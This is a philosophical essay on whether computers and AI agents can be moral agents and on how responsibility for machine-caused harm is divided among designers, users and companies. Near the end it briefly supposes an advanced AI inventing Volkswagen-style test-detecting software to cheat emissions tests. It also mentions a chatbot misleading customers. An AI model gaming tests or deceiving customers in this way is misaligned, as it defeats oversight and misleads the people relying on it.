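### Smallpox and L'Aquila

People can also be responsible for harm done by things that nobody made. Floridi and Sanders point out that science keeps turning natural evil into moral evil. Past generations mostly had to endure floods and famines, whereas people now ask whether anyone could have prevented a disaster. Floridi and Sanders say that any future death from smallpox would certainly be a moral evil. Vaccination had wiped out the disease by 1980, so a new case would probably mean somebody had let the virus out of a laboratory. The virus would be just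 like the one that killed people in 1800, and nobody would call it a moral agent.

This is a good point, but it weakens Floridi and Sanders's case for artificial evil. If a preventable death from a virus that nobody made is a moral evil, it is hard to see why a preventable death from a program that people built, installed and could have switched off should be anything else. Floridi and Sanders would say that autonomous programs are beyond their makers' control, but nobody controls what a virus does inside a patient either. The death is a moral evil because somebody could have prevented the infection.

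A trial in Italy tested how far people can be responsible for the effects of a natural disaster. On 6 April 2009 an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 hit the town of L'Aquila and killed 309 people, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*. Tremors had continued for months, and an official commission had met on 31 March to assess the danger. Prosecutors charged six scientists and a government official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, with manslaughter. They said his reassuring statements had persuaded residents to sleep indoors that night, and that more people died as a result when buildings collapsed.

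Mackinnon (2014) explained that the seven were charged with negligently playing down the risk, although he began his report on the case by saying they had faced jail for failing to predict the earthquake. The difference matters because we can reasonably demand that experts not sound more confident than they are, but not that they make predictions that science cannot make.

In October 2012 the court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In a 943-page explanation, the judge called their level of guilt "particularly high", Physics World reports. The scientists' lawyers argued on appeal that nobody had proved a clear causal link, according to Nature's *Italian seismologists cleared of manslaughter*. In November 2014 three appeal judges cleared the six scientists. They cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years and suspended it. The judges acquitted him over 16 of the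 deaths but not the other 13, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*.

The case then went to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, which can review a verdict's legal basis but not the facts, according to Eos. On 20 November 2015, the court confirmed that the six were innocent, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

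The courts disagreed about who was guilty, but they were always judging what seven people had said and done, and nobody had to decide what kind of agent an earthquake is. A criminal conviction is not the same as moral blame, and the acquittals show how hard it can be to link a disaster to somebody's advice. Still, it made sense to ask whether De Bernardinis had caused people's deaths, and it would have even if the judges had acquitted him too.

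### Eight cases compared

People may therefore have to answer for harm whether or not they made the thing that caused it. A thing is not a moral agent just because people made it or must answer for the harm it causes. If a computer is a moral agent and an avalanche is not, the reason must be something about the computer itself. Floridi and Sanders (2004) try to identify it with three criteria: being interactive, autonomous and adaptive.

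The table applies them from the viewpoint of an outside observer who watches long enough to notice learning but can't see what causes it. The recruitment program is the imaginary version that keeps learning from a company's decisions.

| Case | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive | Made by people | Responds to instruction or criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalanche | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
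| Falling roof tile | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Evolving pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a population | No | No |
| Rabid dog | Yes | Yes | Yes, until it is too ill to learn | Partly, by breeding | Only before it is very ill |
| Chainsaw | Yes | Yes, while it is running | No | Yes | No |
| Landmine | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Recruitment program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, within a task | Yes | Yes |

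Some of these entries are debatable. The tile counts as autonomous only because it keeps falling by itself, much as a pendulum keeps swinging. In 2001 Floridi and Sanders used a stricter definition, which required an autonomous agent to pursue its own goals, so they denied that floods were autonomous. According to an AIhub article, "autonomous" also has two incompatible meanings. Computer scientists use it for a system that carries out operations without a prompt at each step, while moral philosophers follow Kant in using it for a being that governs itself by principles it accepts. Neither the roof tile nor the recruitment program is autonomous in Kant's sense.

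Adaptability separates the program from the avalanche, the tile, the chainsaw and the landmine, but not from the pathogen, which also adapts. If a village's barrier stops one avalanche, that will not make next winter's avalanche take a different route, whereas a program that learns may well find a way round an obstacle.

Suppose a patient with a bacterial infection takes an antibiotic. The bacteria and the patient's body act on each other, and the bacteria divide without prompting. The drug kills the bacteria most sensitive to it, and the survivors multiply. A dose that would have cleared the infection in March has no effect in June. As far as the doctor can see, the infection now follows a different rule in responding to the drug. Menace, the matchbox machine, learned in much the same way, since its operator removed the beads that had led to defeats. The pathogen therefore passes all three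 tests, and because it can kill the patient, it is a moral agent by Floridi and Sanders's definition.

They might object that the population adapts, not any single bacterium. But they count whole organisations as agents, so they can't insist that an agent be a single individual. They might also object that a geneticist sees no change of rule, only bacteria copying their genes with occasional errors and a drug killing some of the bacteria. That is true, but they regard the recruitment program as an agent at the recruiter's level, even though an engineer who inspects it sees no change of rule either.

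Another option is to add the criterion that a moral agent must be artificial. This would exclude the pathogen, but it would also exclude human beings. And if a weapons laboratory made a bacterium identical to one found in the wild, only the laboratory's bacterium would be a moral agent.

Floridi and Sanders could accept that the pathogen is a moral agent, as they already do for animals. Calling a pathogen accountable, in their sense, would mean only that people may alter or destroy it because of the harm it does, which doctors already think. This position is consistent. But the human immune system also learns from infections, so it would presumably be a morally good agent, at least while it kept the person healthy.

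If an infection is a moral agent in the same sense as the recruitment program, calling both moral agents does not explain how they differ. Because a pathogen can adapt, it is a better example for Fritz and colleagues than the avalanche, which Floridi and Sanders can dismiss because it does not learn. Scurvy would not work as well, since it is a lack of vitamin C and involves nothing that could adapt. Some theories of agency would even rank the pathogen above the program, because they count a single living cell as an agent on the grounds that it keeps itself alive and regulates its interactions with its surroundings. The recruitment program does neither.

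### Telling it to stop

Whether people made a thing affects which people should answer for the harm it does. A thing that adapts may have to be stopped differently, because a repair that works today may fail next month. Only the property in the last column of the table, responding to instruction or criticism, has much to do with whether the thing itself is a moral agent. Being answerable partly means that others can tell you what you did wrong and you can change what you do because they were right.

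Nobody can reason with an infection or with the recruitment program. A woman who tells the program that her rating is unfair has no way to get her complaint into its calculations. An engineer can change the program by altering its weights or data, but not by giving it a reason. A healthy dog learns that "no" means it should stop, but not why.

The comparison with an avalanche is much less convincing for a language-model agent than for the recruitment program. Suppose an agent books a train for Thursday, and the user says this is no good because the funeral is on Wednesday. The agent will probably apologise, look for a Wednesday train and check whether the hotel booking also needs to change, without anyone having had to write a rule about funerals. No avalanche, chainsaw or disease does anything like this.

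This still does not show that the agent is answerable. Véliz would say that it has responded to the user's words without understanding why missing a funeral matters, just as her zombie steps off a foot without understanding pain. Also, unless somebody stores the conversation or retrains the model, the agent will start its next task with no trace of the criticism, and may make the same mistake and apologise just as politely. People would soon stop accepting apologies from a person who did this every day.

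A thing can meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria of being interactive, autonomous and adaptive without ever responding to a reason. Someone who thinks that certain computers differ from diseases in a way that matters morally would do better to start with how those computers respond to criticism. The argument would then be about whether a machine can understand criticism, which is close to the question about minds that Floridi and Sanders hoped to avoid.

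## Does calling a computer a moral agent help to settle who is responsible?

A woman finds out that the imaginary recruitment program gave her two stars because her CV contained the word "women's", and that she didn't get an interview because of the rating. She asks the company who is responsible, and an employee replies that the program is a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense. Such an agent deserves no blame, so she still doesn't know whether to complain about the engineer who chose the training data, the manager who cancelled the checks or the recruiter who trusted the rating.

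Fritz and colleagues say that calling a computer a moral agent does not help identify the people who are responsible, because a computer can be a moral agent in this sense without being responsible for anything.

They also think we would lose nothing by no longer calling computers moral agents, since we can repair a faulty program or judge it ethically without doing so. Any link in a causal chain can raise moral questions. For example, a badly designed ballot paper can cause people to lose their votes, and we can ask whether the design was fair without treating the paper as an agent.

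Fritz and Brandt's most serious charge is that the label may lead us to excuse people too early, because someone who has found a "moral agent" behind some harm may stop looking for the people responsible. In their German article, they say that people who use the label accept this risk. If they are right, the label is harmful as well as useless. But they are predicting how people will behave, and only evidence about people's behavior can confirm that.

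### Looking for a source instead of a culprit

Floridi and Sanders would reply that the label is meant to help people correct problems, not assign blame. If a program is doing harm, people should stop it whether or not anybody is to blame, and to do that they have to identify the program as the source.

Floridi and Sanders also doubt that there is always a person to blame. Teams write most software, and a manager's decision or a vague specification can matter as much as any line of code. Programmers use ready-made components of uncertain origin. Programs on the same system interact in ways nobody foresaw, and some programs are generated by other programs. Floridi and Sanders think these difficulties are "insurmountable" for anyone who believes that we can always trace the harm to a human being.

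They are right that people who insist on finding a culprit may pick a scapegoat. But many of the difficulties on the list are about people. We can ask the manager, whoever wrote the specification and whoever chose the components what they did. Dividing the blame among them is difficult, but that does not show that none of them deserves any. If nobody does, we can say so.

Floridi and Sanders do not want to excuse software makers, but they count it as an advantage of their view that we could stop the regress of looking for a responsible individual whenever something evil happens. Ending the search would suit a company whose program was faulty. Whether it should end depends on what investigators have learned about the people involved, and they can learn that without deciding whether the program is a moral agent.

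### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the best-known argument that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can suitably control. With an ordinary machine, he thinks, the manufacturer transfers control to the user through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

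No manual can specify everything a learning machine will do. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and correct any mistake, but nobody can do that with the weights of a neural network. A program that keeps learning in use, by trial and error, has to make mistakes to improve, so a mistake no longer shows that somebody built it badly. When one program evolves another, the designer may not even know the code.

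Matthias gives the example of lifts in an office tower that learn from the flow of passengers. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. In another example, a robot dog finds out that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. The makers could not have predicted either event. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not sufficiently control.
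2. Nobody has sufficient control over some of the things that learning machines do.
3. So it is unjust to hold anybody responsible for those things.
4. Societies cannot do without learning machines.
5. So they must find a new way to deal with the harm.

The second premise covers fewer cases than Matthias thinks. The maker of the lifts could not predict that particular wait, but could have added a rule that nobody waits longer than five minutes. Matthias says in a footnote that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He adds that there might have been no safe alternative. But lifts that do not learn were an alternative, and people had used them for more than a century.

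He also discusses a program that checks tissue samples for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted that it would sometimes identify healthy people as ill. A false alarm can be devastating, but the designers chose to take that risk, probably rightly, so they had not lost control. A patient can still ask whoever brought the program to her village to justify that choice, even if nobody deserves blame for it.

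Matthias would answer that we can know how often a machine goes wrong without being able to prevent it. He says that even if 97% of lifts ran close to their best, this would not rule out errors, and so would not help us decide who is responsible. This argument can't be quite right, because someone who lights a bonfire in a dry wood can be responsible for a forest fire without knowing which trees will burn.

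Machines will still sometimes do harm even though everybody took proper care. This can also happen with machines that don't learn. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole, because of a sandstorm and because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance. If learning machines made such cases much more common, it might be unfair for the public to bear the cost while companies kept the profits. That would be a good reason to change who pays, whether or not the machines are moral agents.

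### Does the label fill the gap?

Matthias says in another footnote that the responsibility gap concerns the human side of the relationship between people and machines, so he does not discuss whether machines are really intelligent. A program that cannot deserve blame does not fill that gap.

We don't need the label to describe the gap either. Matthias concludes that we must attribute some errors to "the machine itself and not to its designer or operator", and he doesn't have to call the machine a moral agent to say so.

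The label could widen the gap, though. We expect a manufacturer to test a ladder before selling it, but we don't expect a school to answer for everything its former pupils do. If people thought of programs as more like former pupils than ladders, they might forgive companies for skipping tests they would otherwise demand.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers respond to such problems by reconsidering moral agency and others by rethinking responsibility. Floridi and Sanders reconsider agency, while the philosopher Daniel Tigard rethinks responsibility. Tigard argued in 2021 that learning machines create no responsibility gap. He sees holding someone responsible as a flexible set of practices, some of which could extend to machines. He draws on David Shoemaker's distinction between treating an act as a sign of what someone is like, asking for the reasons behind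 it, and reacting with resentment or punishment.

If the language-model agent that booked a train for the day after the funeral often gets dates wrong, its user can sensibly call it careless. She can also ask why it chose Thursday, and the answer may be useful even if it isn't fully reliable. Resenting the agent makes much less sense, at least while there is no good reason to think that anything matters to it. So Tigard seems right that holding someone responsible involves more than blaming them, and that some of what it involves is worth doing with a machine.

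But his argument gives us little reason to call the machine a moral agent. Suppose the agent answers that the travel firm had instructed it to book the cheapest day, and the firm's records confirm this. The answer helps to find the people responsible. A flight recorder helps crash investigators in much the same way, and nobody calls it a moral agent. If the agent can only apologise, the user will still want her money back from the firm.

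### Who made the portrait?

Many people share Fritz and colleagues' fear that describing a machine as an agent will excuse human beings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on the habit of treating things as though they were human, warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Describing machines as agents may already have had a similar effect on who gets credit.

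In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a machine-learning program, for $432,500, having expected about $10,000. Obvious, a Paris art collective, had chosen and printed the image, apparently using lightly altered code by Robbie Barrat, who was then 19, and Obvious kept all the money. Yet Christie's said that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind", and Obvious announced that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art".

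Epstein, Levine and colleagues modelled two studies on this case in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). In the first, participants (about 130, judging by the reported statistics) read about an AI system that produced a picture and rated how responsible each party was. In one version the picture sold at a prestigious auction, and in the other it broke copyright law and brought a fine.

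Participants who saw the AI as more human-like than the median rated its responsibility at 4.75 on average, compared with 3.03 among those below the median. The correlation between perceived human-likeness and responsibility was 0.50 when the outcome was bad and 0.21 when it was good. Participants above the median also gave higher responsibility ratings to the technologist who created the learning algorithm and to the crowd whose work had trained it, but they did not hold the artist any less responsible.

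The second study, with about 320 participants, tested whether the way an AI is described changes how people assign responsibility. Some participants read about a tool that a human artist used, and others read about a human-like AI artist. They rated everyone's responsibility and divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people involved. The table shows how the answers changed when the AI was described as an artist rather than a tool. The effect sizes are approximate, in standard deviations, and calculated from the reported test statistics by assuming that the two groups were equally large.

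| | Responsibility | Awards or fines |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Up 0.3 | Not included |
| Artist who used it | Down 0.4 | Down 0.6 |
| Technologist who developed it | Up 0.4 | Up 0.5 |
| Curator who chose the picture | No clear change | No clear change |
| Crowd whose work trained it | No clear change | No clear change |

These effects are small to moderate. The description partly excused the artist, who got less of both, but the technologist got more, so some responsibility moved from one human to another. If people think about hiring in the same way, calling a recruitment program an agent might help a company that bought it and hurt the company that wrote it. The effect on a company like Amazon, which developed its own, is hard to predict.

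Shifting blame away from whoever used a machine isn't always bad. Epstein and colleagues mention the "moral crumple zone", in which people direct their anger at whoever is closest. For example, a passenger might shout at an airport employee because the airline cancelled his flight. A description that led him to complain to the right department would be an improvement.

### Does blaming the machine excuse people?

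Blaming a machine more need not mean blaming people less, just as two people who rob a bank together can each be fully to blame. Surveys that ask people to rank who is responsible can hide this. In the survey for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible, for instance when a student copies a wrong answer to a maths problem from an AI. If the AI moves up in the ranking, another party has to move down, even if the participant thinks everyone is more to blame. Asking participants to rate each party separately avoids this problem.

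Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, predicted that people who perceived a human-like mind in an AI would blame it more and blame the humans involved less. She ran one correlational study, with scenarios based on real events, and two experiments. Perceiving a mind did make people more likely to blame the AI. Joo warns that people could misuse AI as a scapegoat, but blaming the AI more is evidence of scapegoating only if someone else is blamed less. In Epstein and colleagues' first study, people assigned more responsibility to the AI without assigning less to the artist.

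Epstein and colleagues also cite a study by Gill that gives the worry better support. Participants thought it more permissible for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver in an ordinary car to do so. Gill attributed this difference to participants holding the self-driving car responsible. Blaming the machine seems to have made the harm itself look less wrong, which is worse than only shifting the blame.

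The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) give the worry less support. When the experimenters added a developer to a story about a person using an AI, participants judged the AI much as before but gave the user lower ratings. The drop was significant when the AI had medium agency and smaller when it had low agency. Adding the developer therefore partly excused the user rather than the AI. Participants held the developer causally responsible even when they saw the AI as a leading cause of the harm.

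Ratings of causality and blame differed between the low- and medium-agency versions of the AI for both the user and the AI, but not for the developer. It also did not seem to matter to participants whether the developer had ignored the results of safety evaluations for profit or had never carried any out. This suggests that making a product autonomous may not shield its developer from blame, at least if people know what the developer did.

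None of these studies tests Floridi and Sanders's claim that a program can be a moral agent without having a mind. Participants responded to human-like descriptions, to minds they thought they perceived, or to how much an AI did by itself. There is fairly good evidence that people blame a machine more if they think it has a mind, but the evidence that they then blame humans less is mixed. Most people who heard a company call its program a "moral agent" would probably take it to mean that the program has a mind, so Fritz and colleagues' warning is plausible. A better test would give everyone the same story and change only whether it called the program a moral agent.

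### The autonomy defence

Courts have so far decided who pays without deciding whether computers are moral agents. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. As the British Columbia tribunal understood it, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay, because the chatbot was just part of its website.

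California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the system did not cause it, or that somebody else was at fault. A maker can therefore still use part of Matthias's argument, but has to show what people could have foreseen, not just that the machine acted autonomously.

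Even if a program were a moral agent in the full sense, the company that used it might still be responsible. A delivery driver is a moral agent, but if he carelessly knocks somebody down on his round, his employer is generally liable. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) considers applying the same standard to companies that use AI agents. This might have the advantage of giving companies less reason to replace their staff with AI, because they could not escape liability by blaming its "autonomy".

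However, taking away the excuse does not guarantee that the blame will go to the company. In the same study, mock jurors divide the fault among everyone involved, including the AI, and then divide it again without the AI. The study compares their second answers with a benchmark in which the company that deployed the AI takes on all of the AI's share. Any part of that share that goes to someone else is "blame leakage".

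For example, suppose a juror divides the fault as follows:

| | With the AI | Benchmark without the AI | Juror's answer without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 30% | 45% | 36% |
| AI system | 15% | – | – |
| User | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Victim | 45% | 45% | 52% |

Of the AI's fifteen points of fault, nine have shifted away from the company, including seven that have shifted to the victim. These numbers are made up, but a shift of this size could matter a great deal, because in many American states a victim who bears more than half of the fault recovers no damages.

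Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. The directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but leaves out free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a likely defect or causal link. When deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider the effects of any ability it has to keep learning after its sale.

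This would help with some of Matthias's cases. If the galloping robot dog hurt a child, its maker could not escape liability just by saying that the dog had taught itself to gallop. The maker could still try to show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove that defence. The executive who missed his meeting could not use the directive, because it does not cover purely financial losses. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but a rule like this settles only who pays compensation.

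Discrimination alone does not support a claim under the directive either, so the woman with two stars would have to bring hers under equality law. In the EU, an employer can be liable for indirect discrimination if an apparently neutral practice puts women at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. She would not have to show that the program or anyone at the company intended this.

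## What else could a computer be called, if not a moral agent?

Calling the recruitment program a moral agent suggests that it could answer to the woman it gave two stars. But if we call it only a cause, we class it with a gust of wind, even though people chose to build it and could have built it differently. Several writers have looked for a description between the two.

### Johnson's moral entity

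Johnson calls computers *moral entities*. She thinks the debate has pushed people into saying either that computers are moral agents or that they have nothing to do with morality. In her view, they cannot be moral agents because they lack the intendings to act that her conditions for action require. But they are not neutral, because people designed them to behave in particular ways, and that behaviour makes some human actions possible and others easier.

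Johnson therefore examines a *triad* of designer, artefact and user. The designer makes the artefact to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, and the user supplies an input to get something done. She compares the artefact to a prosthetic, because the user could not act in the same way without it. When it does harm, as the landmine did, all three have acted together and deserve moral scrutiny.

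In the recruitment case, the engineers designed the program to turn CVs into star ratings, and a recruiter enters a CV and acts on the rating. We can ask the engineers why they trained the program on the company's past decisions, and the recruiter why she trusted it. We can also ask whether the ratings are fair, though we have to answer that ourselves.

These are sensible questions, but they leave people out. The managers who turned women down in earlier years neither designed nor used the program, yet their decisions explain the two stars better than anything the engineers wrote. Johnson could reply that the triad is part of something larger. She uses "artefact" only for the physical object, and "technology" for the object together with the practices, relationships and knowledge around it. The earlier managers belong to the technology in this sense, but so do many other people, and we can't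 tell from the triad which of them to question.

### Who used the Volkswagen software?

Johnson and Verdicchio later developed the triad further, using the example of Volkswagen's test-detecting software, which the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered in 2015. On the road, the cars' emissions could reach 40 times the legal limit. As far as Johnson and Verdicchio knew, nobody had suggested that the software was responsible for the fraud. Fritz and Brandt were surprised at how little the public discussion dealt with the technology.

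Johnson and Verdicchio add a third kind of agency to the causal agency of the software and the intentional agency of the managers and engineers. The user, the designer and the artefact together have *triadic agency*, which produced the fraud.

The "users" here are Volkswagen's top managers, not the people who drove the cars. The managers wanted a car that would perform well and pass the test, and they delegated the job to the engineers. The managers claimed the engineers had added the software on their own initiative. Johnson and Verdicchio point out that the managers had set both goals and had allegedly created a culture in which engineers were afraid to say they couldn't meet them.

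This improves on the earlier triad because it draws attention to whoever wanted the result as well as whoever operated the machine. Suppose a manager demanded a cheap way to sort CVs and made it risky for the engineers to admit that the scores were biased. She would be a user of the recruitment program in this sense, even if she never saw a score.

Johnson and Verdicchio also imagine that an advanced AI replaces the engineers and comes up with the same trick. The AI then takes the designer's place in the triad, but Johnson and Verdicchio insist that it has only causal agency and can be neither malicious nor negligent. In their view, any malice or negligence must lie with the people who built the AI or authorised its use. Putting the AI in the designer's place fits badly with their own description of designers, who accept a task and intend to complete it. It would be simpler to treat the AI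 as a second artefact, with designers of its own.

Fritz and colleagues object that Johnson's use of "agency" is misleading. Johnson and Verdicchio lend this objection some support, since they blame confusion about agency for unrealistic predictions about AI and then use the word in three senses. One of these is causal agency, which even a falling roof tile has. A reader told that the software was part of the agency behind the fraud could easily take this to mean that it shared the guilt, which Johnson and Verdicchio deny. They could have written that the software "played a causal role" without changing their analysis of who did what.

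### Latour's actants and Verbeek's hybrids

The French sociologist Bruno Latour went much further than Johnson. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, gives Latour's example of a rule that drivers must go slowly through a crowded neighbourhood. A police officer waving cars down can enforce the rule, and so can a speed bump. Latour calls both *actants*, and says that each carries a "program of action" for slowing cars. He also denies that people act alone. When he puts on his seat belt, the flashing light in the car, the engineers behind it and the police all help bring this about. For Latour, if we say that *he* did it, we are only choosing which part of the network to emphasise.

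The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek develops this idea but, as Brey notes, rejects Latour's claim that people and things are on a par. Arzroomchilar and Novotný (2018) write in *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* that he criticises traditional ethics for treating artefacts as passive instruments whose moral relevance depends entirely on human beings. Verbeek argues in *Morality in Design* that we can plausibly ascribe some morality to artefacts, partly because they contribute so much to what people do. For instance, an ultrasound scan can show expectant parents that their child is likely to have a disability, and they then face a decision they would otherwise not have had. Verbeek thinks moral agency is spread over the people and the technology together.

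On this view, the recruiter and the program form a single unit, and that unit turned the woman down. This is partly right, because the program affected what the recruiter noticed as well as what she decided. Without the program, the recruiter might have noticed the woman's experience first, but with two stars beside the name, she may read the same CV looking for its faults.

Fritz and colleagues object that Verbeek's account makes it hard to assign responsibility to anyone. The woman cannot complain to a combination of a recruiter and a program. If she complains to the recruiter, the recruiter can claim to have been only part of what made the decision, and the engineers can claim the same.

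Verbeek partly answers the charge by rejecting Latour's symmetry, which lets him say that people contribute something to the combination that things do not. FutureLearn, in a course on the same hybrid approach, answers more directly that people can show that things matter morally without blaming cars for accidents. Doing so gives people more ways to act responsibly, because they can now consider how to design, introduce and use a thing well.

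This is a good answer to the suspicion that the hybrid view is meant to excuse people. The company's engineers would have to think about how two stars affect how a recruiter reads, which is more than anyone would ask of them if the program were a neutral tool. But all these extra duties fall on people. To find out who neglected one, we have to consider the parts of the combination separately again, and it is hard to see what we gained by calling the combination a moral agent.

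Kroes and Verbeek, in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, ask whether influencing human action is reason enough to attribute morality to things. They describe a less radical alternative, in which an artefact can embody values because its makers' intentions are part of what makes it an artefact. A speed bump would then embody a concern for safety. This account works less well for the recruitment program, since nobody intended it to favour men.

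### Brey's moral factors

Brey judges a concept by whether it highlights something important without obscuring something else. He thinks calling artefacts moral agents highlights how much they shape human behaviour, but obscures the difference between acting for reasons and merely having effects. We can argue with a person about what she ought to do, but to change what a speed bump does, we have to rebuild or remove it. He fears that if we use "moral agent" for both, deliberation and responsibility will become less central to how we think about people. He offers no evidence for this guess about psychology, and people already call chemicals "cleaning agents" without thinking less of human cleaners.

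His alternative is *structural ethics*, the study of networks of people and things and how to rearrange them to produce better results. He means it to complement *individual ethics*, which usually tries to change what people do by appealing to them. A *moral factor* is anything in a network that helps determine a moral outcome or influences how somebody behaves morally. A factor is *positive* if it helps uphold a given moral principle and *negative* if it works against it. It is *intentional* if somebody meant it to contribute that way, and otherwise *accidental*. A speed bump is an intentional factor in safe driving, while a pothole that makes drivers slow down is an accidental one.

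The table applies this to the imaginary recruitment program, given the principle that women and men should have an equal chance of an interview. In this example, nobody at the company wanted to keep women out.

| Moral factor | Effect | Intentional? | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's ratings | Negative | No | Recruiters are less likely to choose women |
| A filter that rejects anyone with fewer than three stars | Negative | No | It settles the outcome before a recruiter sees the CV |
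| A monthly comparison of men's and women's scores | Positive | Yes | Engineers notice the gap and correct it |
| A fault that hides the ratings for a day | Positive | No | Recruiters have to read the CVs themselves |

The company can see from a list like this that it should remove the filter and keep the monthly comparison, even before anyone has worked out who is to blame. It can then ask who introduced the filter. In Brey's scheme only human beings bear responsibility, so the company cannot hold the program responsible in a person's place.

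The word "factor" partly avoids the redundancy objection. Fritz and colleagues asked why a program should count as moral when an avalanche does not. This isn't a problem for Brey, who counts natural objects as moral factors too, including an avalanche that buries a village. But the term conveys very little. Calling the program a moral factor means only that it affected something of moral importance, which the woman with two stars already knew.

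The subdivisions are more useful. If a factor is intentional, investigators should look for whoever intended it, and if it is accidental, for whoever should have noticed it. But they could do this just as well with words like "cause", "harmful" and "on purpose", so "moral factor" is only a convenient label. It is at least a fairly safe one, because few people would blame a factor and look no further.

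Brey suggests another name, *quasi-moral agent*, for a machine that could deliberate about right and wrong but that nobody could sensibly praise or blame. He prefers this to Floridi and Sanders's approach, which drops responsibility from the definition of a moral agent. The recruitment program would not qualify, since it doesn't deliberate about anything.

### Moor's four grades

The philosopher James Moor proposed four grades of ethical agent. An *ethical impact agent* is a machine whose use has moral consequences. An *implicit ethical agent* has a design that keeps it from doing certain kinds of harm. An *explicit ethical agent* itself uses moral considerations to choose what to do. A *full ethical agent*, such as an ordinary adult, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

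The recruitment program is in the lowest grade. It would arguably reach the second if the engineers made it unable to produce a shortlist on which the women's rate was less than 0.8 of the men's. To reach the third, it would have to recognise unfairness and take it into account, perhaps in cases where nobody had set such a limit.

Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, explains the third grade by contrast with Immanuel Kant's prudent merchant, whose self-interest happens to coincide with his duty. Unlike the merchant, an explicit moral agent does the right thing because it has processed the morally relevant features of the situation. It still feels no guilt or compassion, and she does not think it is responsible for what it does. She calls it a moral agent only in a "functional" sense.

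It is hard to say when a program is processing a feature *as* morally relevant. The 0.8 limit would be a number in the program, and so would a limit on how many CVs it handles in an hour. Misselhorn accepts that functional moral agency depends on human purposes and interpretations. She imagines a chatbot that recognises when people are in a mental crisis and offers help. If humanity died out while the chatbot was still running, it would stop being a moral agent, whereas the last surviving human would remain one. But then "moral agent" seems to describe what the chatbot is for, much as "ambulance" describes what a van is for.

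The redundancy objection succeeds against the lowest grade, since using a chainsaw also has moral consequences. The next two grades are more informative, at least for an engineer repairing a system. If an implicit agent treats women unfairly, the engineer should check whether its safeguards are missing or badly designed. If an explicit agent does so, it may have the wrong principles or be misapplying good ones.

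None of the grades settles what a machine's users are responsible for. Misselhorn discusses Ronald Arkin's design for an autonomous weapon, which includes a "responsibility advisor" where the operator must enter a name and duty number to accept responsibility for an operation. She doubts that anyone can take on responsibility by pushing a button. Operators may know only what the system reports and may trust it more than their own judgement, and they are unlikely to stay alert for hours in case they have to intervene within seconds. Letting the programmers escape responsibility also strikes her as unfair.

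A company could likewise make recruiters tick a box to accept responsibility for every rejection. If a recruiter saw only the stars, her tick would prove she was on duty, but not that she was the right person to blame.

### Asking a different question

Behdadi and Munthe think the supply of new names is part of the problem. Besides moral agency, writers have introduced "virtual" agency, "surrogate" agency, "quasi-responsibility" and degrees of both agency and responsibility. Behdadi and Munthe suspect that many people who seem to disagree are using different concepts. They propose that we stop asking what makes something a moral agent and whether a machine could be one, and ask instead how far machines should take part in practices whose participants we normally assume are moral agents. They say we can do this without using the term "moral agent".

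For the recruitment program, this means asking separately whether the company should let it reject people without a human decision, whether the program should have to give a reason, and whether anyone should ask it to apologise. The answers can differ. A company might reasonably let the program recommend people for interview, require a recruiter to explain each rejection, and never pretend that the program was sorry. The language-model agent that booked the wrong train differs because it makes some sense to ask that agent for an explanation.

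Gervais and Nay (2026) take a similar approach to the law in *The Phantom Agent*. They argue that the law can treat what an AI system does as intentional for specific legal purposes without granting the system personhood, consciousness or moral standing, and that this preserves human responsibility. Suppose a rule applies only to intentional deception, and a company's chatbot misleads customers although no employee meant it to. A court could treat the deception as intentional under that rule and make the company pay. The ruling would not be evidence that the chatbot had decided anything.

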